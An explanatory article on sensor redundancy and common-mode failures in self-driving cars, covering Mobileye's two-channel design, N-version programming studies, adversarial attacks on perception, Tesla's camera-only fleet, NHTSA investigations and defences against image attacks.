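Mobileye's self-driving system builds two separate, complete models of the car's surroundings, one from cameras and one from radar and lidar. The company's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that ordinary sensor fusion makes sensors complementary, not redundant, because they all feed a single model. To check that a car could drive using either model alone, Mobileye ran one development fleet on cameras only and another on radar and lidar only. The finished car relies mainly on the camera model, with the radar-lidar model as backup. Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, compared this design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

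Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that if one channel fails, the car can continue safely with the other, whereas a car with early fusion would have to stop driving immediately. It also claims that the design needs far less testing, with tens of thousands of hours of data for a channel instead of hundreds of millions for each update to a fused system.

Numbers of this size could come from a standard statistical rule. To be 95% confident that failures happen less than once in n hours, a company needs about 3n hours of testing without a failure. Showing that one channel fails less than once in 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours, while showing directly that a whole system fails less than once in 100 million hours takes about 300 million. If two channels fail independently, testing each for 30,000 hours can replace the 300-million-hour test.

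Mobileye still held this position in 2026. Its *Autonomous Driving* page listed True Redundancy among its technologies in June, when the company announced its own robotaxi business. The ID. Buzz AD, a robotaxi van that Mobileye is developing with Volkswagen, carries 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*. The plan was to run the van without a driver in the US from the second half of 2026.

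Like late fusion, this design keeps a camera patch from corrupting the lidar data. But the separation can't be complete, because only the cameras can read a traffic light, even though Mobileye wants both channels to sense everything. Both channels also pass their results through the same safety rules, so a mistake in those rules would affect both. A second perception channel probably wouldn't have helped the Waymo car that detected deep water and drove into it anyway.

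### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The independence assumption is older than self-driving cars. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program, and a voter takes the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

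Researchers gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

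The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures had been independent, those individual rates would have led to two or more programs failing on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The published counts also show how much a second program would have helped. On average, a single program failed 702 tests in a million, and two randomly chosen programs both failed 13. That is a 54-fold improvement, but independent failures would have given an improvement of about 1,900-fold. Some pairs were far worse than the average. Version 20, written in California, failed all 323 of the tests that version 8, written in Virginia, failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8.

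The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of the mathematics, not the specification.

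These were student programs of at most about 1,000 lines, all for one problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability but no agreement on how much. Interest in the question has returned because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes. Versions from the same language model may well share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

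### Hard situations defeat both channels

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate development doesn't produce independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a separately developed program fails on input x, which for a car would be a traffic situation. In any one situation, two such programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaged over all situations, this gives:

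P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the channels failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean alone. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between situations, and it is zero only if every situation is equally hard. Otherwise, when one channel fails, the situation is probably hard, so the other channel is more likely than usual to fail too.

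Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing in 1% of situations and no chance of failing in the rest. Each channel then fails in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. Both fail in 0.01 × 0.01² of cases, or 1 in a million, which is a hundred times the rate of 1 in 100 million if their failures were independent. The table shows how the result changes when the same average risk is spread over more or fewer situations. All the numbers are illustrative.

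| Share of situations that are hard | Chance that a channel fails in them | Each channel fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A company that measured only how often each channel fails couldn't tell which row described its cars.

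Engineers often summarize this dependence with one number, the β-factor, which is the probability that a common cause has disabled the other channels when one has failed. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites hardware data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. Even at 0.07, two channels that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together about once in 143,000, or 700 times as often as if they were independent. The data were sparse and didn't come from cars. Littlewood also warns that the β-factor may rise as engineers improve each channel, if they remove faults specific to that channel but leave the shared ones.

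Testing can't easily settle whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. In Mobileye's case, if both channels failed together once in a million hours instead of once in 100 million, a 30,000-hour test would still almost certainly contain no joint failure.

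A company could instead collect camera failures and check whether the radar and lidar failed at the same time. If the cameras fail once every 10,000 hours, collecting 300 failures would take three million hours. If none of them coincided with a radar-lidar failure, the company could be fairly confident that joint failures happen less than once in a million hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million hours would take 30,000 camera failures, or 300 million hours of testing, which the two-channel design was supposed to avoid. Mobileye's design may well be safer than a fused one, but it needs fewer test hours only under an assumption that the shorter tests can't check.

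### Why unlike sensors can do better

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to two channels of the same kind, developed in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to channels developed by different methods, which may find different situations hard. If θA and θB are the failure probabilities of channels A and B in each situation, then:

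P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. Because a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, two different channels can in principle fail together less often than independent ones.

Suppose again that the camera and the lidar each fail only in the 1% of situations that are hard for them, and then only 1% of the time. If a tenth of the camera's hard situations are also hard for the lidar, and the two fail independently in those situations, both fail once in 10 million cases. That is ten times the rate for fully independent failures, but a tenth of the rate when exactly the same situations are hard for both sensors. If no situation is hard for both, they never fail together.

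Darkness impairs cameras but not lidar, and fog impairs both but not radar, so on this theory Mobileye's pairing of lidar with radar makes more sense than a second set of cameras would. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use the term tailored diversity for choosing each layer of defence to be strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. To do this, designers must know where each channel is weak. Making the channels different and hoping that their weaknesses differ too gives less assurance.

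### When an attacker chooses the situation

All these averages depend on how often each situation occurs. Written out in full, the chance of a joint failure is:

P(both fail) = sum over x of P(x) × θA(x) × θB(x)

P(x) is the share of driving done in situation x. Traffic and weather normally determine it, but an attacker can change it. Littlewood and Strigini, who apply the formula to software that detects computer intrusions, point out that attackers control the mix of attacks. Someone who keeps a chosen situation in place at a junction makes P(x) equal to 1 for every car that passes. For those cars, the formula's average reduces to θA(x) × θB(x) for that one situation.

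In the example with two channels of the same kind, an attacker who recreated a hard situation would make both fail on 1 in 10,000 passes instead of 1 in a million. If hard situations were rarer but always defeated both channels, as in the last row of the table, both would fail on every pass through the recreated situation. An attacker can also create a situation that never occurs in ordinary traffic, such as the specially shaped cone that both camera and lidar detectors missed. Such a cone doesn't affect the average failure rate until someone puts one on a road, so a company could drive any number of ordinary miles without discovering the weakness.

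An attacker can also choose a place where a mistake will be dangerous. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Intel and Mobileye, estimates collision rates by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. This treats the two as independent, which is reasonable for random faults, but someone who hides a stop sign will pick a busy junction. The paper cites an estimate that cars on highways are in situations where missing an object matters about 45% of the time, so choosing the moment there would roughly double the danger. On a quiet street, where most errors are harmless, it could increase the danger much more.

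Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring a defence separately against each type of attack. For a car, that would mean separate perception failure rates for patches, lasers and shaped objects. Accident models already make some distinctions of this kind. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, divide driving into eight conditions, according to whether the car is at a junction, moving fast or braking for a hazard, and show that safety can vary between them. But they take the frequency of each condition from recordings of ordinary driving, and an attacker has no reason to follow those frequencies.

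Another way to judge a second channel is by how much extra work it creates for the attacker. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) uses this measure, called adversary effort, in place of time to failure. It examines a motor controller with three encrypted channels and a voter that follows any two that agree. Giving each channel its own key could make an attacker work much harder, but it didn't make up for a serious weakness in the encryption. Similarly, hiding a van with a patch for the cameras and a laser for the lidar takes two simultaneous attacks, but a single shaped object may deceive both sensors.

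### The voting trade-off

The benefit of a second channel also depends on how the system settles disagreements between channels. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks on the camera and lidar succeed independently, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, whether the aim is to hide an obstacle or to create a phantom one.

| Rule | Attacker hides a real obstacle | Attacker creates a phantom |
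|---|---|---|
| The car brakes if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 |
| The car brakes only if both sensors report it | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

The cautious rule is to brake when either sensor reports an obstacle. Compared with using the camera alone, this cuts the success rate of attacks that hide a real obstacle from 0.3 to 0.06, but raises the success rate of attacks that create a phantom obstacle from 0.3 to 0.44.

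If one object attacks both sensors, the two attacks will probably succeed together. In the extreme case, the lidar attack succeeds only when the camera attack does. Under the cautious rule, the probability of successful hiding then rises from 0.06 to 0.2, while that of a successful phantom falls from 0.44 to 0.3. Common causes therefore weaken the protection against hiding, which the rule was meant to provide.

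A third sensor allows a compromise. If an attack on the radar also succeeds with probability 0.2 and the car follows any two sensors that agree, hiding and phantom attacks each succeed with probability 0.136. Compared with the cautious two-sensor rule, this rule makes phantoms much harder to create but more than doubles the success rate of hiding attacks. It works only for objects that all three sensors can detect.

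Whether a false alarm or a missed obstacle is worse depends on what happens after the car stops. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. This is sensible because a train can usually wait. A car that stops in the fast lane of an expressway, as some did in Wuhan, may be hit from behind. But a brief false alarm is usually less dangerous than a missed obstacle. Oboril and colleagues calculate that on a German highway at 130 km/h, a phantom obstacle that lasts one second can cause a serious collision only if the following car is less than 20 metres behind.

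That favours braking on a single sensor's report, at least when there is little time to avoid a collision. With more time, the software could slow the car gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only if another confirms it. A phantom obstacle would then slow the car without stopping it, but it would do the same to every car in the fleet that met it.

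## Are fleets that rely mainly on cameras more exposed?

A car with only cameras is probably easier to deceive with a picture than one that also has lidar or radar, though direct evidence is thin. It is also immune to attacks that use lasers to fool lidar or false signals to fool radar. A fleet's exposure can depend as much on the number of cars and whether they have drivers as on their sensors. Tesla is the obvious case to examine because it has a very large camera-only fleet and because it stopped fitting radar to its cars.

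### How Tesla came to rely on cameras

In 2014, Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, used one camera, a forward-facing radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to measure distances of a few metres. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer in Florida, and the driver died. The system had failed to detect the trailer against the sky. Tesla responded that September with an update that gave radar data an equal role in detecting objects. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said Tesla believed the update would have prevented the crash.

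Five years later, in May 2021, the company reversed course and began building the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without radar. It later turned off the radar in older cars too, and in October 2022 it announced that it would also remove the ultrasonic sensors. Former employees told The Washington Post that engineers had warned Musk that the cars could crash if something obscured the cameras, and that he overruled them.

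Tesla has fitted its cars with its current computer, Hardware 4, and higher-resolution cameras since January 2023. In October 2025, it added a camera in the front bumper, which it hasn't offered to owners of older cars. Tesla's end-to-end network probably has no separate stage at which a radar detector could overrule a camera detector. If Tesla brought radar back, the simplest way would be to mix radar data into the network. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, that arrangement let camera patches defeat lidar.

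### What other fleets carry

Waymo's older Jaguar cars have 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. The newer design it presented in 2024 has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo has also been removing sensors, then, but it has kept all three kinds. Baidu presented the RT6, the main vehicle of its Apollo Go service, in 2022 with 12 cameras, eight lidars, six radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors.

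Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, left lidar out of its P7+ saloon in 2024 but kept radar and ultrasonic sensors. Unlike a Tesla, the P7+ can still measure the distance and speed of a large object without its cameras, though people often describe cars like it as "vision-only".

Cars with lidar as well as cameras have still stopped together, in San Francisco and Wuhan, and nobody has blamed either event on the choice of sensors.

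### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Musk's main technical argument is that a second sensor can add errors. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes his post saying that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio) once Tesla's vision software was good enough.

In theory, this shouldn't happen. If two sensors measure the same distance with independent random errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average of the two has a typical error of:

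σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead is typically out by two metres and the radar's by one. The most accurate weighted average puts a fifth of the weight on the camera and four-fifths on the radar, and is typically out by 0.9 metres, which is better than either sensor alone.

But the formula works only if both sensors are measuring the same object. Many car radars measure height poorly, so an echo that seems to come from a car ahead may come from a bridge. If the bridge is 30 metres nearer than the car, the average distance drops by 24 metres, and the software may brake unnecessarily. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described a similar case where a Tesla with radar slowed down for a bridge when it didn't need to.

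The problem is real, but it comes from how the software combines the data. A program that checked whether the radar and camera were measuring the same object could reject the echo from the bridge. Tesla's position is more convincing as a claim that engineers' time is better spent improving one sensor than making two agree.

Musk also argues that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with their eyes. Human drivers do show that driving by sight is possible, but a network may make different mistakes from a person. A few stickers, for example, may cause a network to misread a stop sign that a person can still read.

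Tesla also claimed in one post that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day, and that FSD can therefore react safely to rare and strange situations. Data on this scale should help with odd vehicles and unusual junctions, but it is much less useful against a deliberate attack, because the recordings can't include a pattern that someone designs next month. Retraining on examples collected after an attack might not stop the next pattern either.

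Every sensor gives an attacker another way to interfere with a car. For example, an attacker can't use a laser to fake a wall in front of a car that has no lidar. This is a point in Tesla's favour, though Musk doesn't seem to emphasise it.

### What the critics say

Critics answer that all cameras fail in the same conditions. Competitors and many experts doubt that cameras alone are reliable enough when visibility is poor, according to TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*. Low sun, fog, dust, and darkness beyond the reach of the headlights can hide an object from every camera facing it.

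Jalopnik argues that these conditions have little effect on radar or lidar. That is broadly right for radar, but fog affects lidar too.

Brad Templeton, a consultant who has worked on self-driving cars, has made another argument for lidar, that it can detect a truck without recognising it as one. The lidar registers something solid ahead, and the car can stop. A camera-based network has to infer that the object is solid, usually from similar examples in its training data. But Templeton's claim that lidar will never miss a truck goes too far, because a strong enough laser can erase a real object's points from the lidar data.

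Several cameras give a car some redundancy. Teslas with the older HW3 computer, for example, have three forward-facing cameras behind the windscreen, which protects them well against a fault in one camera, such as a loose cable.

Having three cameras gives poor protection against low sun, which shines on all of them at once, or against a deceptive scene. If a van carried a deceptive pattern, all three cameras would send the network views of it. Their lenses have different fields of view, so the pattern would have to work at several sizes, but attackers already design for that when they optimise a pattern to work from many distances. Lyu and colleagues' camouflage worked on models that combined several cameras.

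Identical cameras can also share a hardware fault. In January 2026, Tesla changed the housing of its front-facing cameras because plastics in the dashboard and housing were releasing chemicals that could get trapped inside and make the picture less clear. Such a fault develops slowly and could affect several cameras in one car and the same cameras in many cars.

### The investigation into poor visibility

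The best public evidence on camera failures in Tesla's fleet comes from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA must complete this stage before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as an engineering analysis.

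NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.41 million at the first stage of the investigation. It lists nine crashes, one fatal and two with injuries, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

The alleged defect involves both the cameras' inability to see in some conditions and the software meant to warn the driver when the picture is too poor. Tesla added this software, called a degradation detection system, when it moved to cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

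Tesla began work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to under-report such crashes, so nine is probably an undercount, by an unknown amount.

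NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 sets of questions for Tesla, with answers due by 12 August. One set concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, and the title alone is weak evidence that Tesla's engineers wanted the radar back.

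NHTSA also asked which cars have "direct photon counting" and whether it would have helped in the nine crashes. Tesla presented the feature in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare. The name suggests that the network uses raw readings from the camera chip instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve detail in very bright and very dark areas that processing would discard. But they can't recover detail from a saturated pixel or reveal a van behind a cloud of dust.

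The letter's definition of reduced visibility is narrower than the critics' list. It covers only conditions that the car's own equipment can't overcome. According to the letter, headlights may be enough for darkness and wipers for general rain. The investigation therefore provides little evidence about how well Tesla's cameras work on an ordinary dark road.

None of the nine crashes involved a known attack, but the findings are still relevant to attacks. A bright light aimed at the cameras would produce much the same picture as low sun, so software that misses one might miss the other. A patch on a van would probably not trigger a degradation warning even if the software worked perfectly, because the picture would still be sharp and the network would misinterpret what was in it.

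The investigation also doesn't show whether removing radar made the cars less safe, because NHTSA has not published a crash rate for FSD in poor visibility or a comparable rate for cars with radar.

### Phantom braking before and after radar

Complaints of phantom braking, in which a car slows for an obstacle that isn't there, rose after Tesla removed radar, though the before-and-after comparison is rough. The Washington Post counted 34 complaints in the 22 months before November 2021 and at least 107 in the next three months, or about 1.5 a month before and 36 a month after, according to techyes' *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation*.

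NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in February 2022, when it had 354 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By early May, it had 758 (NHTSA, 2022).

The timing of the complaints only loosely matches the removal of radar. Tesla stopped fitting radar in May, but the surge in complaints began in November. Radar-free cars may have taken months to reach the road in large numbers, or something else may have changed in the autumn, such as the software. Publicity also affects complaint numbers. When NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) noted that complaints had coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and press reports.

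The same document gives some support to the radar explanation. Tesla's complaint and field data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Many drivers reported that the car braked on fast, sunlit roads with shadows across them. A shadow can look like an object in a camera image, but it returns no radar echo. NHTSA did not name radar removal as the cause.

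By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's records, and found no collisions. In a typical incident, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver then pressed the accelerator.

A simple calculation shows why this seldom leads to a crash. If a car loses 15 mph, or 6.7 metres per second, at a steady rate over two seconds, a car behind that doesn't slow down gets closer by:

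½ × 6.7 × 2 = 6.7 metres

At 65 mph, a two-second gap is 58 metres, which leaves the following driver plenty of room, but a driver ten metres behind would have a very near miss.

Tesla released two updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla didn't bring back the radar, so this is good evidence for its claim that better software can fix at least some errors that a second sensor would have caught. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as owners getting used to the fault and no longer reporting it.

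Engineers can also reduce false braking by raising the confidence the software needs before it brakes. The car will then brake for fewer shadows, but it may also miss more real vehicles in glare or dust. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether the company's changes to reduce false braking in poor visibility had this effect. If they did, those changes would partly explain both the fall in complaints and the nine crashes.

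NHTSA closed the case because the hazard seemed low, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. The cars in that case slowed down but never stopped completely. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two more serious cases, in which people died in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so readers cannot tell whether a phantom obstacle, another fault or the driver stopped the cars.

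### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a test of the same attack on the same car with its radar on and then off. The closest is a digital test by Cheng and colleagues, in which a patch hurt camera-lidar models only slightly less than a camera-only one. However, the test compared different models, and none came from Tesla or Waymo.

Tesla may be able to make a better comparison for natural conditions. It turned off the radar in cars that already had it, so it could use its records to compare how often the same cars failed in fog or glare before and after the change. The driving software also changed over that period, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would avoid comparing old cars with new ones. In its letter, NHTSA asks for any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the transition.

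For deliberate attacks, the gap between the two designs probably depends on the kind of attack. It could be large for a flat poster of a car on the road, but may be close to zero for a doctored speed limit sign, because only a camera can read it.

### Sensors, fleet size and drivers

The expected number of dangerous errors in a fleet under attack is:

N × e × s × (1 − c)

N is the number of cars, e is the share that encounter an attack, s is the attack's success rate, and c is the share of errors that drivers catch in time. For driverless cars, c is zero.

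Suppose that one car in 1,000 encounters an attack, and that the attack succeeds 2% of the time against cars with several kinds of sensor and 20% of the time against camera-only cars. Suppose also that drivers catch 95% of errors. These rates are illustrative, and no study has measured them. The table starts with a driverless fleet about the size of Waymo's and changes one thing at a time until it reaches a supervised fleet of one million camera-only cars.

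| Fleet | Cars that meet an attack | Expected errors | Errors per million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 driverless cars, several kinds of sensor | 4 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 4,000 driverless cars, cameras only | 4 | 0.8 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 driverless cars, cameras only | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 supervised cars, cameras only | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The supervised fleet has 125 times as many uncaught errors as the first fleet. It has 250 times as many cars and its sensors make errors ten times as likely, but its drivers cut uncaught errors by a factor of 20. Each supervised car is therefore half as likely to make an uncaught error as a driverless car with several kinds of sensor. The difference between the totals comes mostly from the number of cars, though a regulator who looked only at the total would blame the cameras.

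The factor of ten for the sensors is the least certain part. If both kinds of car were fooled 20% of the time, the expected number of errors in the first fleet would be 0.8 instead of 0.08.

The result also depends heavily on how many errors the drivers catch. If they caught 90% instead of 95%, the supervised fleet would have 20 uncaught errors instead of 10, and its risk per car would match that of the driverless fleet with several kinds of sensor. If they caught half, it would have 100 uncaught errors.

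Drivers may not do as well as 95%. In an earlier investigation, NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were, in some circumstances, insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asked why in its July letter. The letter also quotes Musk's reply to a driver who asked whether he could text while using FSD. Musk said yes, depending on the surrounding traffic.

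On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends. Investigators hadn't confirmed that the system was on.

Drivers will also catch more errors from some causes than from others. An alert driver has a good chance of noticing that the car isn't braking for a doctored stop sign, but glare and fog impair the driver's view as well as the camera's. Supervision therefore gives less protection in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating, and would also give less against an attack that used a dazzling light.

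Tesla's driverless cars have only one kind of sensor and no driver. At the rates in the table, about 0.3 errors would be expected among the 1,556 on the Texas register. That is nearly four times the number expected for the driverless fleet with several kinds of sensor, even though that fleet has more than twice as many cars. Separately, NHTSA opened a probe on 9 October into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*.

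In the table, every car is equally likely to meet an attack, which is unrealistic for a single doctored sign. Robotaxis drive all day in a few cities, while privately owned Teslas are spread across the country and spend most of their time parked. If 1,200 robotaxis in a city each drove 250 kilometres a day, and each private owner used FSD for 20 kilometres a day (again, illustrative figures), it would take 15,000 private cars to cover the same distance. At a junction in central San Francisco, the smaller robotaxi fleet could well pass the sign more often.

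## What can limit a fleet-wide failure, and do the rules require it?

An operator can make each car harder to deceive, and it can stop other cars from repeating a failure after the first ones fail. Preventing repeats matters more for a fleet, because no defence tested so far stops every attack. Current rules require carmakers to watch for problems and fix them, but none of the main rules clearly requires evidence of how many cars a single deceptive object could affect.

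### Training on attacks and cleaning the image

Adversarial training shows a model altered images while engineers are still tuning it. If θ stands for the model's internal numbers, the engineers' task is:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest L( f(x + δ), y ) for any δ in S ]

In the part in brackets, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that does the most damage. The engineers then adjust the model to do as well as it can on those worst cases. Training takes longer because each step includes an attack, and the model may not be protected against kinds of change that weren't in S.

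Input cleaning processes the image before it reaches the model and leaves the model unchanged. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes fine speckle. Randomisation resizes or pads the image by random amounts, so a finely tuned pattern no longer lines up. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can remove the pattern by redrawing the image as a more typical one.

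*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these defences on detecting stop signs with YOLOv8 and on estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead with the network from openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system. The distance attacks were tested digitally, by changing the pixels covering that vehicle in each frame of recorded video. The table shows the average error under the strongest distance attack. A positive error, the dangerous kind, means the vehicle was closer than estimated.

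| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Extra time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | None |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on several attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | None |
| Cleaning with a diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 s |

With no defence, a vehicle 15 metres ahead would typically appear almost 50 metres ahead. Three of the defences removed most of that error. But randomisation made distant vehicles seem 21 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. Diffusion cleaning is far too slow, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres in the time needed to clean one frame.

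Adversarial training looks best here, and Chen and colleagues favour it, but they warn that it can reduce accuracy at long range. Their evidence is that, at distances of 60 to 80 metres, the retrained model had an average error of −43 metres on images containing only random noise, compared with 0.1 metres without this training. The retrained model was within 1.5 metres at that range under the three other attacks, so the −43 metre figure may be a quirk of one test or a misprint.

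The stop-sign results for stickers are less encouraging. Under the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, the undefended detector found 83.8% of the signs. Median blurring left this at 83.6%, probably because a sticker is much bigger than the speckle that blurring removes. Adversarial training raised it to 89%, but lowered the overall accuracy score from 89.0 to 82.0. Training on one attack could also make the detector more vulnerable to another. A detector trained only on sticker examples scored 40.8 against a simple digital attack, compared with 72.7 for the undefended detector.

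Little is known about how much these defences reduce performance in ordinary driving. Chen and colleagues report scores on unaltered images for only one defence, contrastive learning, which trains the model to treat different versions of an image alike. That model scored above 99 on unaltered images, but the training improved its scores under attack only modestly.

They also don't report redesigning the attacks to beat the defended models, so their figures probably overstate how well the defenses work. In the earlier work on universal patterns, a new pattern designed against a retrained classifier still worked 76% of the time.

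### A guarantee against small patches

A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no patch within stated limits can change the answer, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. PatchCleanser (Xiang et al., 2022) does this for image classifiers by covering parts of the picture.

The software slides a blank mask over the image and classifies each masked version. If the patch is no bigger than an assumed size, at least one mask hides it completely. When the labels differ, a second round of masks helps identify which label came from a version without the patch. If the classifier gives the right label under every possible pair of masks, no single patch of the assumed size can change the result, wherever the attacker puts it.

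On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. It could guarantee the right label for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. There was no proof that the remaining images were safe, though they weren't necessarily vulnerable.

A patch covering 2% of a square image is about a seventh as wide as the image. A pattern on the back of a van exceeds any fixed size limit once the car behind it is close enough, and the full-body camouflage that Lyu and colleagues put on an Audi leaves almost none of the car's surface unaltered. The method also has to run the classifier many times for each image. A driving system needs to find objects as well as label them, and researchers have extended the idea to detectors, but the guarantee still depends on the patch staying small.

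### Detecting an attack in progress

A car could recognise that something is wrong and slow down instead of trying to read a corrupted image correctly. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between cameras and over time. It takes the left, centre and right camera images from two successive moments and reduces each image to 64 numbers. One part of the network compares the three cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares the two moments. The detector then labels the input as either "normal" or one of three kinds of attack.

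The attacks were blur like that caused when sound disturbs a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects added digitally. All three impaired driving in the CARLA simulator, even though the driving programs' other sensors still worked. Continuous blur cut the driving score of the program Transfuser from 100 to 0.1, and blurring only about two frames a second cut it to 36. These scores come from a single 1,130-metre route, and one setting of the interference attack raised another program's score from 74 to 100, so small differences between scores mean little.

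The AD² detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, with no false alarms, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. An older detector got 98.1% right and took 0.26 milliseconds.

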